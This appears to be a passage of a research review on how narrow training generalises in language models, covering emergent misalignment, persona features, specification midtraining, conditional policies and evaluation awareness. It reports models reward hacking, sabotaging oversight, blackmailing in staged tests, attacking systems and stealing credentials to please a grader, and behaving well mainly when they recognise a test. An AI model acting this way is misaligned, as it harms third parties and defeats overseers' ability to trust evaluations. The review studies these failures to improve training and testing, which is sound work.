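The insecure code alone did not cause the change. Models trained on the same code did not become broadly misaligned when the users in the training data had asked for insecure code, for example to use in teaching. Neither did models trained on secure code or models trained to comply with harmful requests. Betley and colleagues suspect that the change depends on the intention the data imply. Code with an undisclosed flaw could come from an assistant that writes bad code or from one that wants to harm its users. The second explanation is less plausible when the user has asked for the flaw.

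They distinguish emergent misalignment from goal misgeneralisation, because the harmful behaviour is diffuse and doesn't serve any particular goal. The underlying difficulty is similar, though, because in both cases the training data fits more than one account of how to behave.

The effect also occurs outside code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced it with bad advice in each of eight subjects, including law, car maintenance and mathematics. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than absurdly wrong advice. They also produced it with reinforcement learning, by rewarding the model o3-mini for inaccurate answers. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written example, so the broad change must take little information to specify. Training models to cheat on real coding problems made them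 more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned.

Even a broad change can be stronger on inputs that resemble the training data. Betley and colleagues got more misaligned answers from the insecure-code models when they asked for answers in the format of Python code. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on number sequences written by a model told to be evil, and the resulting misalignment was strongest when the test questions were structured like the training prompts. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that training on liberal or conservative conversations changed a model's answers less as the questions became less related to the training, although it also affected a separate task that measured gender bias.

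### Bird names from the nineteenth century

Harmless data can have broad effects too. In 2025, Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird species with nineteenth-century names that are no longer used. The training data contained just 208 names, all from John James Audubon's *Birds of America*. The model then behaved in other conversations as if it were living in that century. For example, it said the US has 38 states and described the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

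In another experiment, a model trained to use the German names of cities now in Poland or Czechia behaved as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s. A model trained to name only Israeli dishes gave partisan pro-Israel answers on politics. Training had made that model's features related to Israel in general more active, but not its features related to Israeli food.

The same process can make a model harmful. The researchers wrote 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. Each answer was harmless on its own and didn't identify him, so a developer who checked them one at a time could have approved them all. A model trained on them adopted a Hitler persona and became broadly misaligned.

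These results are hard to predict from the data, and they depend on the model. The researchers reproduced some of them in models with publicly available weights, but the bird names had a much weaker effect there, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues note in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026).

### Why the broad lesson can be easier to learn

A likely explanation is that the model already has a concept that fits the new data. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that language models learn to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that later training brings out and refines one of them as the assistant. On this view, a narrow dataset is evidence about which character is speaking. For example, a malicious character is more likely than a careful, honest assistant to give a user flawed code without a warning.

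Betley, Cocola and colleagues express this idea in terms of probability. Let $D$ be the bird-name data. One hypothesis, $H_{\text{broad}}$, is that the assistant always speaks as if it were in the nineteenth century. Another, $H_{\text{narrow}}$, is that it does so only when naming birds. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(H_{\text{broad}}\mid D)}{P(H_{\text{narrow}}\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid H_{\text{broad}})}{P(D\mid H_{\text{narrow}})}\times\frac{P(H_{\text{broad}})}{P(H_{\text{narrow}})}$$

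Both hypotheses predict old bird names equally well, so the first fraction on the right is 1. More bird names can't distinguish between them, just as more levels with the coin beside the wall couldn't show whether the agent was pursuing the coin or the wall. A third hypothesis, that the assistant is an ordinary modern assistant, predicts the old names badly. If such an assistant gave an old name one time in ten, the chance of 208 in a row would be $10^{-208}$.

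The choice between the first two then depends on how probable each was before fine-tuning. Pretraining text contains many nineteenth-century speakers, but presumably none who sound that way only when discussing birds. If this makes the broad hypothesis 1,000 times as probable as the narrow one, it will still be 1,000 times as probable after any number of bird names. But if the training data also includes two modern answers to questions about other subjects, and the narrow hypothesis gives each a probability of 99% and the broad one 1%, the ratio falls to $1000/99^2$, or about 0.1, making the narrow hypothesis more probable. A few distinguishing examples can therefore outweigh a strong prior, at least for an ideal reasoner, which neural networks only approximate.

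There is some direct evidence that the broad solution is simpler for networks than the narrow one. Turner and colleagues, cited by Betley, Cocola and colleagues, fine-tuned models on harmful medical advice. A model that misbehaved only on medical questions needed larger changes to its weights than a broadly misaligned one to reach the same performance on the training data.

The fine-tuning on bird names was also brief and could adjust the model only in limited ways, so the model probably relied on concepts it already had. Similarly, among Yang and Park's 278 models of city locations, those that generalised best after fine-tuning tended to be the ones whose weights had changed least. When the researchers restricted how much fine-tuning could alter a model's internal map of the cities, only models that already had a good map learned the new task.

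Training doesn't always favour the broad solution. Pretraining can also supply concepts specific to a situation, and some models learn to misbehave only in graded tasks.

### Looking for the characters inside the model

Wang and colleagues looked for such characters inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. They compared the model before and after training on bad advice and found ten features, out of 2.1 million, that most strongly controlled misalignment. Several related to sarcasm. The one with the strongest effect was most active in ordinary text on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

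Other research traces these features back to pretraining. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, identified similar features in four open models and searched a million web documents for related text. The search repeatedly returned stories about villains and domination. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) finds that in OLMo-3, an open language model, patterns of activity for several character traits were present after 0.22% of pretraining. Betley and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in a base model, so the effect doesn't depend on earlier safety training.

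Nadaf tested whether a model needs such a structure before it can become broadly misaligned. Nadaf compared the model's internal activity when it read the same responses attributed to a reckless speaker and to a cautious one. The differences were similar across four unrelated subjects, and Nadaf used them to define a small set of directions in the model's activity. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning on bad advice cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the identified directions to the original model's activity, without fine-tuning, raised misalignment to as high as 45.4%.

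This is the most direct evidence that narrow training uses something already in the model, but it comes from a single model with 14 billion parameters. Blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning to give bad advice, so it may have removed the ability to represent any bad character, which is cruder than separating a broad lesson from a narrow one.

Some results fit the account less well. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) applied the same insecure-code training to versions of a model saved at different points in pretraining, and some became more misaligned while others became slightly safer. Pretraining evidently affects what a model learns from the code, but the concept selected can change from one point to the next. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) notes that the persona account doesn't predict how coherent the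 new character will be. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning may both select a different character and damage the model's ability to tell characters apart.

A more basic objection is that emergent misalignment is partly an artefact. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect but found it more brittle than earlier work implied. The models' internal changes went back and forth during training, whether the models were becoming more or less aligned. The paper argues that surface properties of the datasets and evaluation choices may explain some of the apparent misalignment. Several teams have found the effect in many models and datasets, so it is unlikely to be wholly an artefact, but its measured rates are less certain than its existence.

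### How much contrary data does it take?

When a dataset mixes good and bad examples, a single bad character no longer explains all of it. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect responses in sets of 6,000. Broad misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong, but for code it took 75% insecure examples. The toxic persona feature became more active with as little as 5% bad data, a level at which the model's answers showed no misalignment.

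Broad misalignment was also easy to reverse. About 120 examples of secure code reduced it to 0.1% in a model that had trained on 6,000 insecure ones. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%, although that model remained more likely to write insecure code. If training changed which character the model plays, that would explain why so little data was enough. The researchers caution that other kinds of misalignment may be harder to remove.

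The effect of making the bad data more varied is less clear. When Nadaf spread a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects, 26.9% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with an average of 15.4% when the data covered one subject. This difference could have been due to chance. With an equally varied mixture of good data, only 1.0% of answers were misaligned, so variety alone didn't cause the misalignment.

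### Explaining the data in advance

Developers could try to use this dependence on earlier concepts by teaching a model the right interpretation before it sees the examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Model Spec Midtraining* with midtraining on documents about a *model specification*, which describes how a model should behave.

Their simplest experiment used preferences about cheese. The fine-tuning conversations favoured cream cheese over Brie, for example, which could reflect a preference for affordable things, a preference for American things, or just a taste in cheese. One copy of a small Llama model first trained on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and another trained on documents that explained them by pro-American values. Both then trained on identical conversations. The first came to prefer cheaper items in areas such as art and transport,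 and the second took more pro-American positions on politics. The earlier documents determined which value each model generalised from the same ambiguous data.

The researchers then used the method to reduce harmful behaviour in two larger models from the Qwen family. The specification explained, for instance, how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They fine-tuned the models on single exchanges with a user. The tests resembled the email dilemma in which Claude 4 resorted to blackmail, and the harmful options included leaking information and endangering an employee. The table gives average misbehaviour rates.

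| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| General instruction training only | 68% | 54% |
| Example conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Specification documents, then example conversations | 5% | 7% |

Training on both the documents and the conversations worked much better than training on either alone. With the documents, the models needed 10 to 60 times fewer example conversations to reach the same performance. This advantage may shrink with enough good examples, since Qwen3 did about equally well without the documents after training on up to 80,000 conversations that included reasoning. But both rates were near zero by then, so the tests could no longer show any difference.

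### Reasons or more rules?

Li and colleagues also compared ways of writing the specification, all with the same five rules. One version gave only the rules, another also explained the values behind them, and a third was as long as the second but had more detailed rules instead of explanations.

Both longer versions reduced misbehaviour compared with the bare rules. They differed most clearly in how often a model reinterpreted its own safety rules to justify a harmful action. Qwen2.5 did this 20% of the time with the bare rules, 12% with the detailed rules and 2% with the explanations. For Qwen3, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%. The explanations may have narrowed what the model learned, as in Kutasov and colleagues' data. But the result doesn't show that reasons can replace rules, since every version included the rules and adding more rules also helped.

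### When the examples disagree with the documents

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, checked these results independently. The models that Li and colleagues had released misbehaved at close to the published rates in the email tests. The cheese experiment was less reliable. If $T$ is the strength of the value a model shows, the documents change the lesson of the cheese conversations only if

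$$T_{\text{both}}-T_{\text{cheese only}}-T_{\text{documents only}}+T_{\text{neither}}>0$$

This subtraction matters because documents praising America might make a model more pro-American even without the cheese data. Across six models and two values, the result was clearly positive in six of the twelve cases, marginally positive in one, and indistinguishable from zero in five. Documents can therefore affect how a model interprets ambiguous data, but in small models this effect is inconsistent.

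Baines and colleagues then built a test in which a model assigns trading crews to routes, either by following a charter with rules about fairness or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a large open model, on 190 million tokens of documents favouring one approach, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples. In the ambiguous version, both approaches led to the same choice in every example. In the other version, 164 of the examples (2%) favoured the approach that the documents did not. The table shows what the models did when the two approaches called for different choices.

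| Documents in favour of | Fine-tuning examples | Choices that matched the documents |
|---|---|---|
| The charter | All ambiguous | 90% |
| The charter | 2% favoured profit | 13% |
| Profit | All ambiguous | 92% |
| Profit | 2% favoured the charter | 46% |

When the examples were ambiguous, the prior created by the documents determined which objective the model learned, but 164 examples that distinguished between the objectives were enough to overturn that prior. In ordinary chats, the model that had switched to pursuing profit still endorsed the charter about as often as the model that followed the charter, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the change.

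Documents gave more protection in the email tests than with the trading crews. When 2% of the examples contradicted the specification, Qwen2.5 misbehaved 31% of the time if it had read the documents and 65% if it hadn't. Without the conflicting examples, the rate after reading the documents was 6%, so a developer who accidentally rewards bad behaviour in a few cases could still lose much of the benefit.

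The documents also had limited success in extending good behaviour to rules that the examples left out. The charter had seven rules that could decide a case, and fine-tuning demonstrated five of them. Models followed those five almost perfectly, with or without the documents. Documents about all seven raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, and from 26% to 37% in a smaller model. These gains shrank when the documents described the two rules without showing anyone applying them.

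### OpenAI's stories about well-behaved AIs

Midtraining had less effect in OpenAI's experiment, which used documents from *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026). In that paper, adding more text about well-behaved AIs to the pretraining data of 6.9-billion-parameter models cut misalignment from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened the effect but didn't eliminate it.

OpenAI took a pretrained model about the size of its o4-mini and trained it on 230,000 of these documents (about 340 million tokens), including film plots, news articles and textbook chapters in which an AI faces a choice and does the right thing. A second copy was trained on documents in which the AI does the wrong thing, and a third on neither. OpenAI then trained all three to reason, using supervised examples and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and related questions, but gave them no safety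 training.

On multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, the model trained on documents about good AIs scored highest and the model trained on documents about bad AIs scored lowest, as expected. On five of seven tests that used chats, these two models did about equally well, and on all seven, both did at least as well as the third model. On one test of concern for human well-being, the model trained on documents about bad AIs did best. On tests in which the models acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that any discussion of misalignment, however the AI in the document behaves, may make the subject more salient to a model and help it learn good behaviour later.

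### Why the results differ

The most important difference is probably the training that followed the documents. Li and colleagues then trained on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour the documents explained. OpenAI deliberately left out such training to measure the effect of the documents alone, so its models had no examples of good behaviour to interpret. In the Qwen models, too, documents alone had much less effect than documents and conversations together. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* found that documents about subjects such as factory farming changed a model's attitude to closely related questions but not its behaviour on other tasks.

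Reinforcement learning may also have weakened the effect. In one version of the trading test, Baines and colleagues replaced the ambiguous fine-tuning examples with reinforcement learning on ambiguous tasks. In models that answered without reasoning first, the charter documents then raised compliance by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 after supervised fine-tuning. But the benefits of Anthropic's constitutional documents survived reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. The behaviour that later training rewards may therefore matter more than whether that training uses reinforcement learning. Training on mathematics does little to reward a model for keeping or using what it has read about good behaviour.

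The amount of text is a less likely explanation, since OpenAI used about eight times the 41 million tokens that Li and colleagues used for their Qwen models. OpenAI's documents also explained why the AI had rejected the alternative, so they were more than accounts of good deeds. However, they were about fictional AIs in general, whereas a specification describes how the model itself should behave. A model can learn what a fictional AI would do without treating it as a guide to its own behaviour.

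The choice of tests also explains some of the disagreement. One of OpenAI's chat tests was a blackmail scenario from the same family as the email tests. On that test, both kinds of document improved behaviour substantially, and stories about good AIs helped more than stories about bad ones. The two studies therefore agree more closely on their most similar tests than their overall conclusions suggest. OpenAI also warns that documents about AI safety could raise scores by making a model better at recognising tests, without improving its behaviour in situations it does not identify as tests.

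## When does training teach a model to tell situations apart, and how can that be detected?

A model that recognises a test can behave well in it without behaving well anywhere else. This is an example of a *conditional policy*, behaviour that depends on how the model classifies its situation. Some conditional behaviour is desirable, since a good assistant writes differently for a child and for a lawyer. It becomes a problem when a model pursues the intended objective only in situations that resemble its training. Varied training doesn't rule this out and can even encourage it, because a model that can tell its training distributions apart can learn to behave differently in each.

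### Several habits in place of one objective

Suppose a developer trains a model on customer-service chats, where raters reward honesty, and on programming tasks, where a program rewards any code that passes its tests. A model that was honest everywhere would do well in both. So would a model that was honest in chats and rigged the tests whenever it could. Let $R_e(\pi)$ be the reward that policy $\pi$ earns in training distribution $e$. If the model can always tell from its input which distribution it is in, then

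$$\max_{\pi}\sum_{e}R_e(\pi)=\sum_{e}\max_{\pi_e}R_e(\pi_e)$$

The left-hand side is the highest total reward that one model can earn, and the right-hand side is the total that separate specialists, one for each distribution, would earn. The two are equal, so a model made up of specialists can do as well in training as any other model, even if the specialists share no objective. Training on an additional distribution may therefore only add another specialist to the model.

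Training then produces a common objective only if inductive bias favours it. One rule is usually simpler than ten, but that advantage can disappear if the common rule fits one of the distributions badly, as honesty does when the programming tasks reward cheating. If the model instead learns a separate rule for each distribution, its behaviour in a new situation depends on which rule the situation triggers. For example, a request to correct a company's accounts until an automatic check passes looks partly like a chat and partly like a programming task, so it could trigger either rule.

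### How reward chooses among policies

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, describe such a model as a weighted mixture:

$$\pi_w(y\mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,\pi_i(y\mid x)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is a response, $\pi_i$ is one of $N$ conditional policies, and $w_i$ is the probability that the model acts on $\pi_i$. Reinforcement learning could change the policies themselves, or it could change only how often the model uses each one.

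The researchers worked out what happens in the second case. Let $r_i$ be the average reward that policy $i$ earns in training and $\bar r$ the average for the whole mixture. They write each weight as $w_i=e^{\eta_i}/\sum_j e^{\eta_j}$, so that the weights always add up to 1. Following the gradient of the reward then changes each $\eta_i$ at the rate

$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt}=w_i\,(r_i-\bar r)$$

A policy gains weight if its reward is above average and loses weight otherwise. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that the weight of every policy with less than the highest reward shrinks toward zero, and that when two policies tie for the highest reward, the one that starts with more weight keeps increasing its lead.

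For example, suppose a model acts on a policy of general honesty 30% of the time, a policy of limited honesty (being honest only in situations like its training) 50% of the time, and a policy of never being honest the remaining 20%. Training rewards honesty, so the first two policies earn 1 and the third earns 0. Training removes the third policy, as the developers would hope. But limited honesty also becomes more common relative to general honesty, even though both earn the same reward, because it was more common at the start. The proof assumes that the policies stay fixed, but real training can alter them too.

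### Alice and Bob

To test whether a real language model would behave like this, Barzdukas and colleagues built one that contained two policies. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, on 1,500 multiple-choice examples, each labelled "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". Half the examples came from a character called Alice, who answered correctly under label A and refused under label B. The other half came from a character called Bob, who did the reverse. The fine-tuned model opened its answers with "I am Alice" or "I am Bob" about equally often, whatever the label.

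They then used reinforcement learning on questions with label A only, and rewarded correct answers without rewarding either name. The model came to answer as Alice every time. Its accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 under label A, close to the original Gemma's 0.65, but fell from 0.40 to 0 under label B. The questions under the two labels were identical, so the model had not lost the ability to answer them. Training on label B instead had the opposite effect, destroying performance under label A.

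The same thing happened with three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. It also happened when the researchers replaced the labels with two different sets of questions. In another version, the policies differed in whether the model reasoned in English or Chinese. The split was slightly less clean in that version, because a model that training had pushed toward Chinese sometimes went back to English and occasionally answered a question it should have refused.

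The next experiment had six labels, A to F, and 20 policies, each answering under a different set of three labels and refusing under the other three. Training on A, D and F selected the one policy that answered under all three. Accuracy rose to about 60% under those labels and fell to zero under B, C and E. The developers of such a model would have seen it succeed on all three training distributions.

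A third experiment used years as labels and imitated a developer who keeps a model up to date by training it on recent tasks. The model had three policies, which answered questions labelled up to 2024, up to 2025 and up to 2026. At first it acted mostly on the 2024 policy. After training on questions labelled 2025, it used the 2025 policy 81% of the time. The 2026 policy would have earned just as much reward but had started with less weight. After training on questions labelled 2026, the model used the 2026 policy 96% of the time. Its accuracy on questions labelled 2027 was zero throughout.

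The researchers built these models to fail. Training on reward can only select among the policies a model already has, and no policy in the second experiment answered under all six labels, and none in the third answered questions from 2027. If a model's mixture of policies had included a generally competent one, training might have kept it, depending on how common it was at the start. The experiments show that a model can succeed in several training distributions and fail completely in others that need the same skill. They don't measure how often ordinary training produces mixtures like the ones in these models.

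### Tags that name a language

Ordinary models can also learn to obey an instruction in some situations and ignore it in others. In one set of experiments, researchers started with a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model that already followed tags specifying which language to use. They fine-tuned it on another model's answers to everyday questions, with a limited choice of tags, and then gave it a tag for Spanish. The table shows how it responded.

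| Languages named in the training tags | Behaviour when the tag named Spanish |
|---|---|
| English | Ignored the tag and answered in English |
| English, French and German | Obeyed the tag |
| English, British English and Scottish English | Ignored the tag and answered in some form of English |

Every training example in the first row fits both "follow the tag" and "speak English". French and German examples are distinguishing situations because they rule out "speak English". British and Scottish English examples add two more tags but still fit "speak English", so training on three distributions taught the model no more about the tag than training on one.

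A small calculation suggests why a model might stop following an instruction it followed before. Let the tag $t$ be 1 for English and −1 for Spanish, and suppose the model speaks English when the score $a+bt$ is positive and Spanish when it is negative. At first $a=0$ and $b=2$, so the tag alone determines the language. If the tag is always 1 in training, the examples fix only the sum $a+b=2$. Training often includes a slight penalty on large weights, which favours $a=b=1$, the smallest weights with this sum. The score for a Spanish tag is then 0, so the model no longer chooses Spanish. If training includes both tags, the examples also fix $a-b=-2$, and the only solution is $a=0$ and $b=2$.

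This explanation is incomplete because it does not explain why the model kept most of its other unused abilities. Small changes to the prompts could also reverse the result. A model trained only with Spanish tags still obeyed an English one. A model that always had to mention plants in training kept mentioning them when told to mention animals, but one trained to mention elephants switched to cats when asked. The model still ignored the new instruction when general instruction-following data was added, even at 90% of the total. The researchers doubt that any short theory would predict all of their results.

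One of their tests resembles the experiment with years. The prompt told a Qwen model to write like a seven-year-old if the year was 2025 and formally otherwise, and in training the year was always 2025. Afterwards, the model wrote like a child in 2026 as well, whereas the model that Barzdukas and colleagues built kept refusing in every year it had not been trained on. The Qwen model started with a single policy that depended on the year in the prompt, while the other model started with several separate policies. Training on one kind of situation can therefore erase a distinction between situations or leave it in place, depending on how the model represents that distinction before training.

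A model can learn to show a behaviour mainly when the prompt contains a fixed phrase. Smaller Qwen models were trained on playful answers in French, with every prompt opening with the same request for a playful answer. They later used little French when prompts opened neutrally. Wording the request in thousands of different ways during training restored most of the French. In some cases, a fixed opening unrelated to the answers also limited the behaviour to prompts that contained it, but in another case it made the behaviour carry over better.

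Training encourages a model to use a feature when the rewarded behaviour changes with it, and to ignore the feature when it varies independently of that behaviour. Developers want a model to respond to a language tag, but not to whether its work is being graded. Training still encourages the model to distinguish graded tasks from others if cheating earns reward in graded tasks and honesty earns it everywhere else.

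### Cheating only when there is a grader

Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, tested this at close to full scale. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, used reinforcement learning to train a model the size of the company's Opus models on 80 environments from Anthropic's real training. They knew that all 80 were open to reward hacking, which means earning a high score by cheating instead of doing the task as intended. They consider the result a plausible picture of what might have happened without the company's efforts to prevent reward hacking.

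The model, called Hacker-Opus, learned to cheat, and its cheating spread to graded tasks far more serious than those in its training. In one simulation, the researchers told it that it had access to the real internet and must not attack anything outside the exercise. It attacked another organisation's systems anyway, after noting that they seemed real. In another simulation, it stole credentials, moved through a network of computers and tried to take control of the grader. It also gave advice on making biological weapons when a grader would reward that. The version from before this training never carried out an unauthorised attack.

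Hacker-Opus appeared aligned when there was no clear grader and no reward to gain by misbehaving. The researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotaged research or sought reward beyond the task it was working on. This pattern differs from emergent misalignment, which spreads to unrelated conversations.

A single objective can produce behaviour that depends on the situation. Hacker-Opus may have one policy for graded tasks and another for everything else, or it may have a single objective, to satisfy whatever grader is present, which has no effect when there is no grader. The model's written reasoning in the attacks showed a strong desire for a high score, and Qi and colleagues describe it as seeking reward within each task. The two accounts predict different behaviour if the model came to believe that someone was secretly grading an ordinary request. *Measuring Reward-Seeking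 by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), develops a similar test, which gives a model contrasting beliefs about what a grader rewards and measures whether its behaviour follows them.

Whether a model tells situations apart affects what further alignment training would do. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* points out that a model seeking graders' approval might learn only that graders approve of aligned behaviour. It would then behave well wherever it expected a grader, but the training might not affect its behaviour elsewhere.

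*Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment* discusses an earlier Anthropic experiment in which training unintentionally produced a different kind of split. When the model learned to cheat in real coding environments, it also became misaligned much more broadly, for example by considering malicious goals and sabotaging research. Safety training on ordinary chats then made it behave well in chats but not when it worked as an agent. More varied safety training helped. It is not clear why cheating had such broad effects in this model and more limited ones in Hacker-Opus, since the models and their training differed.

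Qi and colleagues found it very hard to tell from normal alignment tests that Hacker-Opus was misaligned. Many of these tests contain no obvious grader, and the model behaved well in situations without one.

### When training uses up a test

Kutasov and colleagues found that when developers respond to a failed test by training on similar situations, the model's test score can improve without its behaviour improving elsewhere. Such training can also teach a model what tests look like. Staged dilemmas tend to share odd features, such as an email that reveals a secret just before a shutdown, or a maintenance period in which nobody will record what the model does. A model can learn to behave well when these features are present, much as the Qwen model learned to speak English.

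The best-documented case is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. It took deceptive actions only twice in about 52,000 runs of Anthropic's blackmail, sabotage and framing scenarios, but it also often remarked that it seemed to be in a test, which is called *evaluation awareness*. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that an early version, tested by the UK government's AI Security Institute, mentioned being tested in 16.6% of runs, compared with 3.5% for the older Sonnet 4. When the institute asked the models directly whether a situation was a test, Sonnet 4.5 was no better at telling than earlier models. Training seems to have made the model think about being tested more often, while its ability to recognise a test stayed about the same.

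Anthropic did not have a full explanation but expected that the cause was related to its safety training, which had expanded to cover behaviour broadly similar to some of the tests. It also looked inside the model and found that, on staged dilemmas, features that respond to fake or suspicious content, fiction and machine-generated text were more active at the end of the training than at an early stage.

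To measure how much this affected behaviour, Anthropic's researchers weakened the model's internal signals of being in a test and reran the tests. The table shows the results for three sets of scenarios, with Sonnet 4 for comparison.

| Scenarios | Runs in which Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test | Misbehaviour, unaltered | Misbehaviour, awareness weakened | Misbehaviour, Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
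| Honeypots very similar to its training | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the signal | About 11% |
| Sabotage of research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent | Over 40% |
| Framing a user for financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

The rise in misbehaviour was largest on the honeypots closest to the training data. Weakening ten random features on those honeypots caused no misbehaviour, so the rise was not just a result of disturbing the network. Some of the model's good behaviour therefore depended on recognising the test. Sonnet 4.5 still never misbehaved more than Sonnet 4, which suggests that most of the improvement on research sabotage was real. A version of Sonnet 4.5 from earlier in training was more sensitive to the same treatment and in some cases misbehaved more than Sonnet 4, so later training also seems to have improved the model in ways that did not depend on recognising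 tests.

Discarding every run in which the model mentions a test doesn't fully correct for awareness, because the model may be aware without saying so. In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 refused to delete incriminating files and said nothing about being tested, but it deleted them when one of the signals was weakened. This is suggestive evidence that unspoken awareness had contributed to the refusal, although weakening the signal may also have damaged the model's reasoning.

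Anthropic found no sign that the model was trying to deceive anyone. Recognising a test may just have made its ethical principles more salient, and the altered model mostly complied with harmful instructions instead of pursuing goals of its own. Whether or not the model intends to deceive, a developer who relies on the test will overestimate how well it behaves in situations it takes to be real.

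### Is it enough to stop training on tests?

Evidence from later models suggests that leaving test-like scenarios out of training would not be enough to prevent evaluation awareness. Claude Opus 4.5 ended up mentioning tests about as often as Sonnet 4.5, although its training procedure was different, according to a speaker in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. In its system card for Opus 4.5, Anthropic attributes the model's evaluation awareness partly to training that encouraged it to think about the motives behind a prompt. Such training could help a model notice attempts to manipulate it, but it could also help the model notice tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, because they look much the same.

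Training may have this effect even if it includes no ethical dilemmas. OpenAI studied reinforcement learning meant to improve the abilities of o3 and later models, and found that as training went on, the models reasoned more about how someone might grade or oversee them. They did this in games and ability tests as well as in alignment tests. OpenAI calls such reasoning *metagaming*. Reward for high scores would plausibly encourage it, because working out what a grader rewards is often useful.

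Awareness of being tested does not always have a large effect on behaviour. When Anthropic weakened the internal signals of this awareness in Opus 4.5, misbehaviour rose only slightly, and weakening random features had a similar but smaller effect in one set of tests. Anthropic nevertheless stopped using the blackmail, sabotage and framing scenarios as its main evidence on this kind of risk, because the model recognised them so often. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that the internal signals of Claude Sonnet 5 could largely distinguish tests from real use, with modest effects on behaviour so far. Such a model has most of what it would need for a conditional policy, but whether it acts on the distinction depends on whether training encourages it to.

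### Leaving out whole domains

Developers commonly hold back a random share of their examples for testing. This shows whether a model has memorised its training data, but not whether it behaves differently in other kinds of situation, because the held-back examples come from the same kinds as the training examples. In the experiment with six labels, the model would have scored about 60% on new questions under A, D and F, but it scored zero on questions under B, C and E.

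A better test leaves out an entire domain. Suppose a developer has alignment data for chats, programming, research, office work and customer service. The developer can train a model on the first four and test it on customer service, then repeat the process with a new model for each of the other domains, leaving that domain out of training and testing on it. If good behaviour carries over every time, the developer has some evidence that the models learned a common objective rather than a separate habit for each domain.

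The number of domains matters more than the number of questions in each. Suppose a model behaves badly in a tenth of all the domains it will meet, and developers test it thoroughly in $k$ domains chosen at random. The chance that they miss every bad one is

$$(1-0.1)^k$$

With five domains, the chance of missing a problem is 59%, and with 20 it is 12%. It takes 29 domains to bring it below 5%. Ten thousand more questions in a domain where the model behaves well would not change these figures. Developers cannot choose domains at random from all future uses, so the real chance may be higher.

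Domains should also differ in the features that a model might use to divide up situations. If every medical and legal example is a short chat with one user, leaving law out of training and then testing on it will not reveal a model that behaves well only in chats. Hacker-Opus suggests dividing situations by whether there is a grader. The experiment with years suggests testing on situations that look more recent than anything in training. Tests should also cover combinations of features, since a model might behave well in short tasks with tools and in long tasks without them, but not in long tasks with tools.

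Once developers train a model on a held-out domain, they can no longer use that domain to test how well the model generalises. The domain also gradually becomes a less reliable test if they never train on it but keep choosing between versions of the model by how well each does there. One solution is to reserve some domains for a single final test. Developers then can't train on those domains, which may be the ones where training would help most.

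### Comparing tests with real use

A model may recognise a test even when the domain is new to it. Developers can check for this by comparing the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in use. In December 2026, OpenAI described this comparison as part of its approach. The company uses fixed sets of test tasks, observations of models in training and real use, and AI agents that search for misbehaviour. It expects each method to miss things that the others catch.

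In one of its comparisons, models that often reasoned about grading respected warnings more in real use than in similar tests. This is surprising, because one would expect a model that suspects a test to behave better in it. OpenAI's experiments suggest that the result is partly due to what the model infers about the test's purpose. For example, a model might try to get around a warning if it takes the warning to be an obstacle in a test of its problem-solving. Evaluation awareness can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is, so developers can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

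Another method is to take a real conversation that a user had with an earlier model, remove identifying details and let a new model continue it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that replaying conversations in this way predicted how often models would misbehave after release. The method did better than others for types of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half. Models also suspected they were being tested about as often in the replayed conversations as in real use, but more often in traditional tests.

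Replaying an agent's work is harder, because a new model may take an action that the old one didn't. OpenAI uses a separate language model to simulate the tools' responses, based on a copy of the files and a record of the original session. Mistakes in these simulated responses can reveal that the situation is artificial. The conversations also need to be recent and representative. OpenAI notes that people who share their chats publicly may use models for different things than people who keep theirs private, and that uses have changed over the past few years.

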